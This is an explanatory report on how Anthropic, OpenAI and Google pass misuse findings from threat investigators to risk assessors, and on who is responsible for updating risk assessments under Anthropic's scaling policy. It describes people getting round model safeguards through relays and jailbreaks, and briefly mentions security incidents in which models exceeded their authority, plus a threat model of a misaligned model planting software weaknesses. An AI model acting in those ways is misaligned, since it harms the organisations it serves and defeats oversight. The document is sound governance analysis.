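# Who inside AI developers is responsible for updating risk assessments when misuse is found

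## What must happen between finding misuse and updating a risk assessment?

At companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), some staff test a model before release to see what it can do, for instance whether it could help a person with a biology degree make a weapon. After the release, other staff watch for customers who try to do harm with it. The tests inform a risk assessment, which is the developer's written judgement of how likely its models are to contribute to severe harm, given their abilities and the protections around them. The monitoring produces misuse findings, which are conclusions, reached after investigation, that people used or tried to use a model for harm. A misuse finding can show that the risk assessment was wrong, but only if someone passes it to the people who wrote the assessment and one of them is responsible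 for responding.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

Most large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models and what they will do at each level of risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. All twelve describe safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely once a model is in use.

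Help with a known biological weapon is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and to use them. OpenAI's equivalent, as METR quotes it, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person can do without it. The threshold is based on a threat model, which is a plausible route from the ability to a catastrophe. In this case, a small group with little training gets the expertise it lacks from the model.

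When it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described the logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model crosses the threshold, stricter safeguards follow. For biological weapons, these include classifiers (programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks.

It is harder to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold than to set the threshold. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, asks companies to explain how they will tell. Anthropic acknowledges a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such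 studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

Evidence from real use should be valuable in this situation because tests measure what a model can do for a cooperative tester. They cannot establish that anyone would use that ability in a real weapons programme, as Anthropic concedes.

### From a signal to a changed judgement

Nine things have to happen. Software or a person detects possible misuse, an investigator works out what happened, the company acts, usually by closing accounts, and someone writes up the case. Someone then sends the write-up to the people who assess risk, who weigh it against a threat model. A person with authority decides whether to change the assessment, someone records the decision, and the company reports it to those who need to know.

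A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows the first four. In May 2026 a classifier blocked every exchange tied to a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to study how it spreads and escapes immunity. The work could help develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic still opened an investigation because the application named a military research institute as the place of work.

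Anthropic's investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not sell its service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies, but the operator returned within days.

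The other five steps take place inside the company, and they are slower and less visible. An assessor who received this case would first have to decide which threat model it belongs to. The users were working virologists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Because they were experts, the case provides little evidence about whether a novice could make a known weapon. It is more relevant to the policy's threshold for models that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. The evidence on that threshold is mixed, because the classifier blocked the original requests, but after the bans Claude gave editorial help with the research outputs and wrote much of the code that steered biology questions towards more permissive models. The assessor would also have to establish what the scientists got from Claude that they could not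 have got elsewhere, which the company does not need to know to ban them.

Many findings have no corresponding threshold. Anthropic's threat report covers seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of its models' abilities. The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, so only biological misuse of the seven has its own threshold. OpenAI likewise moved persuasion out of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaving it to usage rules and misuse investigations. An investigator who finds an alarming propaganda operation can get the accounts closed but has no threshold to compare the case with.

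If assessors review a finding and conclude that the old judgement stands, that counts as an update here, provided they record the conclusion. Without a record, nobody can later tell whether the assessors considered the finding and dismissed it or never saw it.

### Safeguard fixes and assessment updates

A safeguard fix changes a classifier, usage policy or access rule after a finding, to stop the misuse from happening again. It can follow within hours. In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for responding to jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get round a model's protections. It would patch the vulnerability, retrain and test the classifiers, and adjust the model's instructions in the meantime if the patch was not ready.

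To update a risk assessment, a company asks whether its earlier judgement of the risk was mistaken. It reopens a threat model, a threshold determination or a risk rating, and may place the model under stricter rules or change nothing and record why.

A company can find misuse every day without ever updating its risk assessment. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about two a day. Anthropic used the analysis to update its classifiers and widen its detection of risky behaviour. Most bans probably shouldn't lead to a change in the risk assessment, since one more phishing kit teaches an assessor nothing. But a surprising case, or many ordinary ones taken together, can show that the assessment is wrong. Suppose an assessment assumes that novices gain little from a model,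 and over six months investigators ban thirty novices who each got further than the assessors had thought possible. Even if every ban is correct and the company patches every hole, the assumption will stay in the assessment unless someone considers the thirty cases together.

Published procedures focus more on stopping misuse and improving safeguards than on updating risk assessments. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates serious misuse, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Strengthen" means improving classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and none of the six steps takes a finding back to the risk assessment. A short public page is weak evidence of what staff do internally, but Anthropic's formal documents also classify the team's work as a safeguard. Its policy lists threat intelligence among its protections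 against biological misuse, and a company-wide risk assessment puts it under risk mitigations. This classification is reasonable, but it means that detected misuse counts as evidence that the risk is under control, even though some of it may show that the risk is larger than the company believed.

The reporting schedule can also delay an update. Anthropic publishes its risk assessment, which it calls a Risk Report, every three to six months. Between reports, it promises extra analysis only if it publicly releases a new, significantly more capable model or internally uses a new one that poses significantly greater risks. Even a disturbing discovery about how people use an existing model does not trigger this analysis. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, so a finding from the end of July could wait for a report due between mid-November and mid-February, unless the company chose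 to act sooner. OpenAI promises more broadly to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but its summary of its framework does not include a similar promise to reassess what a model can do.

Assessment updates do happen. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August document raised the company's rating of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from very low to low. The article's headline referred to another part of the document, which described an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in running the classifiers against biological weapons. Switching the classifiers on is a safeguard fix, while revisiting the biological rating in the February 2026 report, which the company wrote during the gap, is an assessment update. Neither of these began with a misuse finding.

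Building new evaluations is an intermediate step between banning an account and updating a risk assessment. When Anthropic published its misuse cases in surveillance and conventional weapons, its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, built new evaluations to accompany them. Evidence of real misuse had then reached the people who measure capability, which a ban alone does not achieve. Someone still has to decide how the scores should affect the risk rating.

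### Who is responsible, in four senses

"Responsible" covers four jobs in this chain. A company can fill some of them and leave the others empty.

Someone must pass the finding to the risk assessors. This is a duty only if it comes with a criterion and a deadline, such as "any case involving a pathogen, within two days". Otherwise it depends on whether a busy investigator thinks of the risk assessors and knows which of them to contact. Someone else must then decide whether to change the risk rating. That person needs the authority to change it and an obligation to give an explicit answer.

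Other people must also be told of the decision, usually directors or trustees and sometimes a regulator. They can object or ask questions, but they normally hear after others have made the decision, and what they learn depends on what the decision-makers show them.

Last, someone must check that all these steps happened, and that person should not have carried out any of them. Outside reviewers can do part of this. METR had access to non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Such a review is a useful check on reasoning but is poor at catching missed hand-offs, because a reviewer who starts from a finished assessment has no obvious way to notice a finding that investigators never passed on. Anthropic also commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether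 it kept its procedural commitments, but that review can test only written duties.

A finding can get lost between teams even when a company has assigned a team to each step, because each team answers only for its own step. Investigators may post a case in a message channel and it may never reach the assessors. The investigators can then truthfully report that they shared the case, and the assessors can truthfully report that they considered everything they received. Neither team has much reason to check for lost findings, since passing one on takes time and may delay a launch, and an assessor who hears nothing has no cause to ask.

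Responsibility for the whole process, from finding misuse to updating the risk assessment, means that one person or body can take any serious finding and say where it is now, who has to act next and what has been decided. Anthropic puts an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Senior roles like these help with misuse only if misuse findings must reach the people who hold them.

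### Misuse and incidents that a model causes

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In a model-caused incident, the model does damage or exceeds its authority without any user intending it. These call for different threat models. Misuse requires assessing uplift, meaning how much the model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, and how well safeguards hold against determined people. For a model-caused incident, the assessment covers the model's own behaviour and the controls that limit what it can do.

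In practice, the reports often go through the same steps. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to account for three security incidents involving its models in test environments run by outside organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response: wider monitoring of its internal use of AI agents, and a set of practices that it asked every outside tester of less restricted models to adopt. Both are safeguard fixes in the terms used above.

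A follow-up letter from US Representative Casar's office instead asked whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned of such an incident, and whether the company, having reviewed 141,006 test runs, could now affirm that there were only three. A mishandled misuse case would raise the same questions about who knew, whom they told and whether that person could act. The comparison has limits. Security engineers may be the first to learn of an incident, and embarrassment may lead a company to escalate harm it caused itself faster than misconduct by a stranger. If a warning goes unheeded even then, a less embarrassing report about a banned customer is unlikely to get more attention.

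## Which teams find misuse, and what do they pass on?

A developer can learn of misuse from software, a reviewer, an investigator, a tester or an outsider's tip. The source considerably affects what risk assessors could learn from a case, because a blocked request, a closed account and a long case file about the same user contain very different evidence.

### Automated checks and human reviewers

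Much detection begins with software. Classifiers act during an exchange, while offline monitoring searches stored exchanges so staff can look for patterns across many sessions. Anthropic searched thirty days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Some misuse looks innocent in any single exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau sent requests for price quotes and supplier lists, each of which also looked routine. Weapons developers deliberately split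 their work across sessions so that each part would look innocent.

Offline monitoring has a different weakness in that it needs stored text. Some services offer zero data retention, where the provider does not keep the content, and the platform behind the chikungunya case used such a service to hide what its customers asked. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention for its Fable model so that it can detect misuse. Even when the text is stored, staff may be wrong about who sent it. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and in another case criminals spent about three weeks using an access key they had stolen from a business. Counts of blocked requests are therefore a poor guide to how much misuse there is.

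Trust and safety teams apply the usage policy to activity that software or users flag. They handle many accounts, and their output is usually a decision about an account, such as a suspension. They have little reason to work out who is behind an account or how much the model helped. A reviewer who looked separately at the nine accounts of one Russian drone-building group would have seen ordinary freelance work in eight of them.

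The recorded reason for a ban can also mislead. Anthropic closed the accounts of two researchers for evading its regional restrictions, though they were also redesigning toxins. A tally of bans by policy might list both as location violations, and an assessor looking for biology cases would then miss them.

Anthropic's investigators get some of their leads from its enforcement team. Google says its trust and safety and AI development teams work closely with its threat intelligence, security and modelling staff. Neither company's description includes a rule for which cases a reviewer must pass on.

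### Anthropic's six steps

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team handles the cases that need an investigator. A case from northern Yemen shows how the six steps Anthropic lists, from detection to sharing, work in practice.

Leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. In the Yemen case, Anthropic was already looking for weapons development when it detected a group working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. Its investigators then found that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers, with one copy of Claude writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing. Safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

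Attributing a case means working out who is behind it, where the evidence allows. Anthropic has published only a location for the Yemen group. It judged the Russian drone builders to be a small freelance team, though it could not verify their claims of defence ministry funding.

Anthropic disrupted the Yemen group by banning its accounts, but only after the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude. Anthropic used its weapons investigations to strengthen its safeguards, and it recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It also shared what it knew about the group with public and private partners.

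A risk assessor could use much of this, particularly the failed blocks, the replacement of engineers and the software that survived the ban. In cyber cases, Anthropic's investigators also try to measure uplift by asking how AI changed an attacker's speed, scale and depth. But Anthropic doesn't include the risk assessment in its "strengthen" step.

That omission suggests only that Anthropic presents better safeguards, but not better risk assessments, as a product of its investigations. Investigators may still share their findings with the assessors, since a page of about a hundred words could easily leave out a routine hand-off. The Frontier Red Team's new evaluations suggest some contact with people who measure capability.

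The omission is harder to dismiss in the threat report's chapter on biology, where Anthropic had more room. Anthropic lists its safeguards, enforcement and threat intelligence processes as recipients of those findings, but not its risk assessment. Biology is the subject in that report with a capability threshold, so a reader would expect the risk assessment to be mentioned if sending cases to it were standard practice. But Anthropic also uses the same cases to argue that only vetted users should get its most advanced biological help, so someone was evidently using them to think about more than classifiers. An outsider still cannot tell whether investigators are required to send such cases to the assessors or only allowed to.

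Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes Threat Intelligence as a dedicated team within the company's Safeguards organisation, which fits the team's focus on safeguards. Job advertisements are weaker evidence, because they describe what a company hopes a recruit will do and can go out of date. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*, which survives as a copy on a job board, asks for someone to develop signals of abuse, write intelligence reports and turn findings into systematic improvements.

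### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI's sequence is shorter. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) refers to tools for detecting, investigating, disrupting and exposing covert influence operations. OpenAI exposes these operations in public threat reports, which it began publishing in February 2024. It had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

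A typical case file covers who the actor was, how they behaved, what they got the model to write and what impact they had. OpenAI measures the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spread. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts one Chinese campaign in the lowest category because it stayed on a single platform and few people engaged with it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian campaign in Latin America its first five, the second-highest level. The campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

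A high rating on this scale does not mean that AI provided much uplift. The Russian campaign ran a fake think tank whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that may have mattered more than anything ChatGPT wrote. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators compared AI-written posts from a single batch and found that some got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. They concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

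Some of OpenAI's case files do address capability. After a phishing investigation, OpenAI reported that the attackers had become faster and more fluent, but that it saw no sign the model had taken them beyond well-documented public techniques. This finding appears in the impact paragraph of an enforcement report, but it addresses nearly the same question a risk assessor asks about uplift. Because the finding is reassuring and comes from the company that sells the model, an assessor would want to see the attackers' exchanges with the model.

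The evidence in these files is often thin. For two of its scam cases, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, and it could not verify their claims about victims or earnings. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. An assessor who took such material at face value could easily overestimate what the model had made possible.

OpenAI's June 2026 report does not mention the company's Preparedness Framework or a risk assessment. Neither does OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026), which ends with bans, warnings to partners and authorities, and steps to keep the scammers from returning. But influence operations and fraud fall outside the framework's thresholds, so the omission is less significant than it would be in a biology case. Public information about reporting lines is also sparse. OpenAI's community forum lists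 Ben Nimmo as principal investigator on a team called Intelligence and Investigations, which confirms that the team exists but not whom it reports to.

Google's investigators have a wider view because the Google Threat Intelligence Group follows attackers across the internet as well as in Gemini, Google's AI model. In its May 2026 report, Google described attackers using relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which no developer could fully observe from its own logs. Google also announced the first attacker it had found with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped develop. An assessor of cyber risk would want to know whether Gemini could help develop such an exploit.

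Google says it uses what it learns in product development and may change the model itself as well as the classifiers. It also says that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, develops threat models and creates new evaluations and training techniques to address misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the two groups presented their February findings together. Of these accounts, Google's describes the closest link between investigators and people who think about future risk. But when Google explains how it uses its findings, it does not connect them to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds.

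In its September report, Anthropic cites July 2026 research by Microsoft Threat Intelligence on a method of stealing data and delivering malware, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group was using the same method. The group broke into the systems of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used Claude throughout its operations. Because Microsoft's research is about an attack technique, outsiders learn little from it about how Microsoft assesses its own models.

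In these accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe what they do with their findings, but none names the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Tests, bounties and tips

A frontier red team produces test results, which assessors can compare with a threshold more easily than they can compare a case file. Anthropic's new evaluations cover tasks such as working out people's locations from scraps of information and engineering a drone to hit a moving target, and its models are making steady progress on them. But testers have to imagine how someone would misuse the model, and they may miss some methods. The Yemen group divided work among several copies of Claude, which a tester could reproduce if an investigator passed on the details.

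Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, including ways around a model's safeguards. Staff can reproduce the reported flaw, so it makes sense to send the report to whoever can fix it. A bounty report proves that a trick works, but not whether anyone has used it to do harm. The company may also know little about the person it is paying. One attacker in Anthropic's September cases claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

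Outside tips cover what a developer cannot observe, such as victims, social media posts and the use of competing models. OpenAI's July scam investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. A developer may also see only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence campaign, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other models. When Anthropic investigated the dating-app studio, it told other AI companies how the studio was using their models. Such sharing lets other companies detect misuse of their own models, and governments receive some of the same material.

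Information from beyond the platform can also correct a developer's estimate of how much its model contributes to an operation. ChatGPT refused to help a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. Investigators could count the refusal as a success for the safeguard. An assessor would also note that the operators had other means, because judging uplift requires comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do without it.

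### Why investigators and assessors work apart

Investigators work against opponents who move fast. In one break-in that Anthropic studied, attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. An investigator who stops to write a memo for the risk assessors has less time to close accounts. The assessors publish their document every few months, and by the time they have questions, the investigator is probably on another case.

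Investigators and risk assessors also have different incentives. An investigation can end in a visible success, with a network shut down and a report published, while an assessor who concludes that the old risk rating was too low creates work for colleagues and may delay a launch. They need different evidence too. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, so they are useful to other investigators but a bad sample for estimating how common any kind of misuse is. A larger set, such as the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed, is better for that.

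Secrecy also limits what investigators and risk assessors learn from each other. In its published biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, as well as the specific agents and techniques, which an assessor would most need to judge the threat. Colleagues inside the company can presumably see more, but investigators have reasons to limit access even there, because case files contain customers' private text and partners may restrict how their leads are used. Test results on an unreleased model are also sensitive, and an investigator who has not seen them may not realise that a customer's odd request bears on a question the assessors have been unable to settle.

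## Who is responsible at Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This version took effect on 8 July and governed the August Risk Report. The policy is fairly precise about who writes, reviews and approves that report, but it has no rule about who must tell its writers when investigators find misuse.

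### How Anthropic makes a Risk Report

Under section 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and write a draft. Anthropic does not say which teams they come from, so they may or may not include threat investigators. The company then collects internal feedback to find weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the officer receive the report and the feedback, and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two.

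After approving a report, the two executives must promptly send it, along with the internal feedback and their decisions, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose the board. Anthropic needs explicit approval from these bodies only when it relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, the claim that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. A misuse finding that made Anthropic's own risk look higher would not by itself require the board's approval.

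The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens with the changes to the policy since February, including changes to governance and review. According to the policy's changelog, in April the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, published in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and said that, in the trust's position, he would request one next time.

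Without such a request, section 3.6 requires outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model that gave people dangerous help with biological weapons but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger the requirement, however many misuse cases investigators had found.

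Internal feedback is probably the best chance to catch a missing case. An investigator who read the draft could object that it left out a recent investigation, and the objection would go with the report to the chief executive and later to the board. But the policy does not specify which staff Anthropic must ask. When Anthropic assessed sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it gave the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more widely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a draft internal review of the February Risk Report, so someone had critiqued that report too.

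In August Anthropic also published Claude's review of the chapter on misalignment. Mowshowitz reports that he and Claude both worry that a company that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. An AI reviewer could also look for missed misuse cases, but only if Anthropic gave it the investigators' files to compare with the draft.

Staff can also object after approval, since Anthropic promises to share the final report internally. Until July, it had to give the unredacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Now it must give that version to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to everyone else with regular clearance. Anthropic says some information is important to the assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That is a fair reason, but an investigator who gets the redacted version may be unable to tell whether the full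 report covers a sensitive case.

### What the officer can do

Under Section 4, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. The officer also makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports that staff may have broken the policy, and decides how to interpret it in unclear cases.

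These powers look broad enough to solve the hand-off problem. As part of overseeing the policy's implementation, an officer could order investigators to report every case involving a pathogen within two days, or put an investigator on the drafting team. But the officer is not obliged to do either, and an officer who never heard of a serious case would not be violating the policy.

The chief executive's involvement has a similar limit. Because the most senior person in the company approves the assessment, nobody can later claim that the decision belonged to someone else. But approvers at that level are also far from the investigations. They see what the drafters wrote and what the reviewers said about it, so they are unlikely to hear about anything that neither group knew.

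### No duty to send a finding

No clause in version 3.4 requires the Threat Intelligence team, or the Safeguards organisation it belongs to, to send findings to the people who write the Risk Report. The relevant duties all fall on those writers. Under section 3.3, they are to document evaluations of each model, "as appropriate" any other evidence they considered, and any further considerations material to the analysis. In section 3.2, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds.

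An author who knew that novices were getting dangerous help from Claude could hardly leave that out and still comply with these clauses. The authors could also satisfy section 3.2 by asking the investigators about misuse. But the policy's example of investigating the case for risk is capability evaluation, and an author who ran thorough tests and never asked about misuse could argue that they had made a significant effort.

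In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss past changes to its protections, missed goals on its safety roadmap, and decisions to use powerful new models internally between reports. It must say whether those internal decisions still look reasonable given any noteworthy new information. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring Anthropic to reconsider a judgement when new evidence arrives, and it does not cover the decision to sell a model to the public. Anthropic does assess all its publicly deployed models in every report, which gives it a regular occasion to notice that customers have proved an earlier judgement wrong, but it does not have to revisit that judgement and explain what changed.

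The rules in section 3.1 for analysis between reports are narrower still. They apply only when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or has an internal model that poses significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research. For an internal model, Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that the risk is significantly greater. Version 3.3 revised these rules in May, and Anthropic describes the change only as refining its approach to the risks of individual models.

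Suppose Anthropic releases a model in June, and in October investigators find that people with no training have been using it to get much further towards a weapon than its tests had suggested. The first trigger would not apply because the model has already been released, and the second does not cover weapons. Anthropic could still publish an analysis, and it may pause a deployment in any circumstances, but no clause would require it to do either before the next regular report.

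The second trigger shows that Anthropic could write a better rule. Its 30-day period starts when the company reaches a conclusion about a model it already has, whatever led to that conclusion. If the clause also covered chemical and biological weapons and models sold to the public, a serious misuse finding could start that period. Anthropic amended its policy four times between February and July, but the changelog records no such extension.

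### Threat intelligence as a safeguard

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy lists threat intelligence, along with bug bounties and red-teaming, as a way to continually assess the threat of jailbreaks. The investigators' findings therefore count mainly as evidence about whether the protections work.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized the same way. It lists threat intelligence (section 4.5.2.5) and rapid response (4.5.2.6) among the mitigations for known chemical and biological weapons. It covers the models' capabilities separately in section 4.4, and its summary of those capabilities relies on evaluations showing a high level of biology and chemistry knowledge.

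Anthropic's overall judgement of risk takes account of evidence from the field at one point. The company considers whether anyone has made public a highly effective universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the protections on almost any question, and how it dealt with those it found. The February assessment therefore has a place for an investigator's discovery of such a jailbreak in circulation. A case where a user got surprisingly valuable help without a jailbreak, perhaps by asking questions that looked harmless one at a time, fits less easily. It concerns the uplift from the model, and could be important even if every classifier worked as designed.

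When Anthropic describes an activity as a mitigation in a Risk Report, section 3.2 also requires it to either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. This gives the report's authors a reason to look for failures in the company's own protections, such as the eleven-month classifier gap that The Next Web reported from the August document. If Anthropic cut its threat intelligence team in half, it would presumably have to report that too. But if that team found that its colleagues had badly underestimated how much the model helped attackers, the report would include the finding only if its authors heard about it and thought it material.

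In the August chapter on misalignment, Anthropic uses observed problems more directly. It divides the risk into harm from known misalignment and harm from misalignment it may have missed, and argues for each estimate separately. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can add up expected harm this way, but he welcomes the definitions. The approach would suit misuse too. An assessor would estimate the harm from misuse that investigators had found, then the harm from misuse they had probably missed, and would have to talk to the investigators to make the first estimate.

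### Why cyber misuse has no place in the Risk Report

The largest gap is hacking, which Anthropic puts first among the harms in its September threat report, though its policy has no threshold for it. The February Risk Report has a chapter for each of the policy's four thresholds and none for cyberattacks by people using Claude. The report describes hacking as something a misaligned model might do to an organisation that uses it, by inserting weaknesses into the organisation's software and exploiting them.

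The August report kept to the same core subjects. Mowshowitz called it odd to leave cyber out "even now". He understood the argument for leaving it out to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but said that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

The reason Anthropic gives, in general terms, is that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A ransomware gang that uses Claude to extort a hospital does serious damage but falls far short of that standard. There is a sensible case for keeping a document about catastrophes short enough to do well, and the August report is already 186 pages long.

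The argument is weak because it depends on facts that can change. Whether AI-assisted hacking could destabilise global systems depends partly on what attackers can now do, and Anthropic's investigators have some of the best evidence on this. In the September report, Anthropic argues that AI's help across a whole attack is a greater danger than the mass production of exploits that many commentators fear. With that help, attackers can work faster and against more targets, with fewer resources. In its study of accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how well they orchestrate their tools, and no longer for their technical skill.

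Both conclusions are about threat models. The second should concern anyone whose assessment assumes that serious attacks require scarce experts, an assumption also behind the policy's threshold for novel biological weapons. Section 3.3 requires each Risk Report to document the criteria Anthropic uses to choose which catastrophic risks to assess, which provides a place to raise such points. Someone could use the cyber findings to question whether those criteria still justify leaving out hacking, but the policy doesn't assign that job to anyone in particular.

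### Where cyber findings go instead

Much of what investigators learn about hacking is used by their own organisation. For example, the study of banned accounts led to better classifiers and detection. In the February report, Anthropic says that its usage policy and the ongoing work of its Safeguards and Security teams address concerns outside the catastrophic risks covered there. So the people who find cyber misuse work in the organisation that handles it, which probably helps it fix safeguards quickly. It also means that no separate group of assessors has to reconsider how dangerous Claude is when hackers use it.

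Misuse findings could also go into system cards. Anthropic publishes one with each model it releases, assessing abilities that could be dangerous as well as useful, which would include hacking. A new model's card could draw on what investigators learned from customers of the previous model. But Anthropic writes the cards to match its release schedule, so a discovery about a model already on sale has to wait for the next release, when the card will assess a different model.

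Misuse findings could also bear on the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic chose to address them outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. A cyber case could therefore matter under the law without affecting the Risk Report. Section 4 defines the Responsible Scaling Officer's job as implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy. That definition doesn't make the officer responsible for the compliance framework, although Anthropic could give the same person both jobs.

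Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who favors stronger regulation, has criticized the framework as a weaker alternative to the policy, with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces Calvin's list of complaints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of his own that included SB 53, aggressive filtering of biology requests and the company's extensive reports on its models. Calvin's objection about internal use has little bearing on criminals who hack with the public version of Claude. His broader complaint, that Anthropic has moved part of its risk management into a weaker document, matters more here because the policy has no chapter on cyber misuse.

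### From fixed tests to executive judgement

Anthropic expanded the officer's duties in October 2024, in the same policy revision that dropped evaluations specified in advance. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had included them. The revision instead required an overall case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that preset tests could miss emerging risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The revision also added internal critique and separate reports on what models could do and how well the company had protected them.

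Anthropic also published its first-year failings at that time. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. Its plans for stronger protections that year included regularly updating its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, bug bounties and red-teaming. It set out no similar process for updating its capability reports with data from the field.

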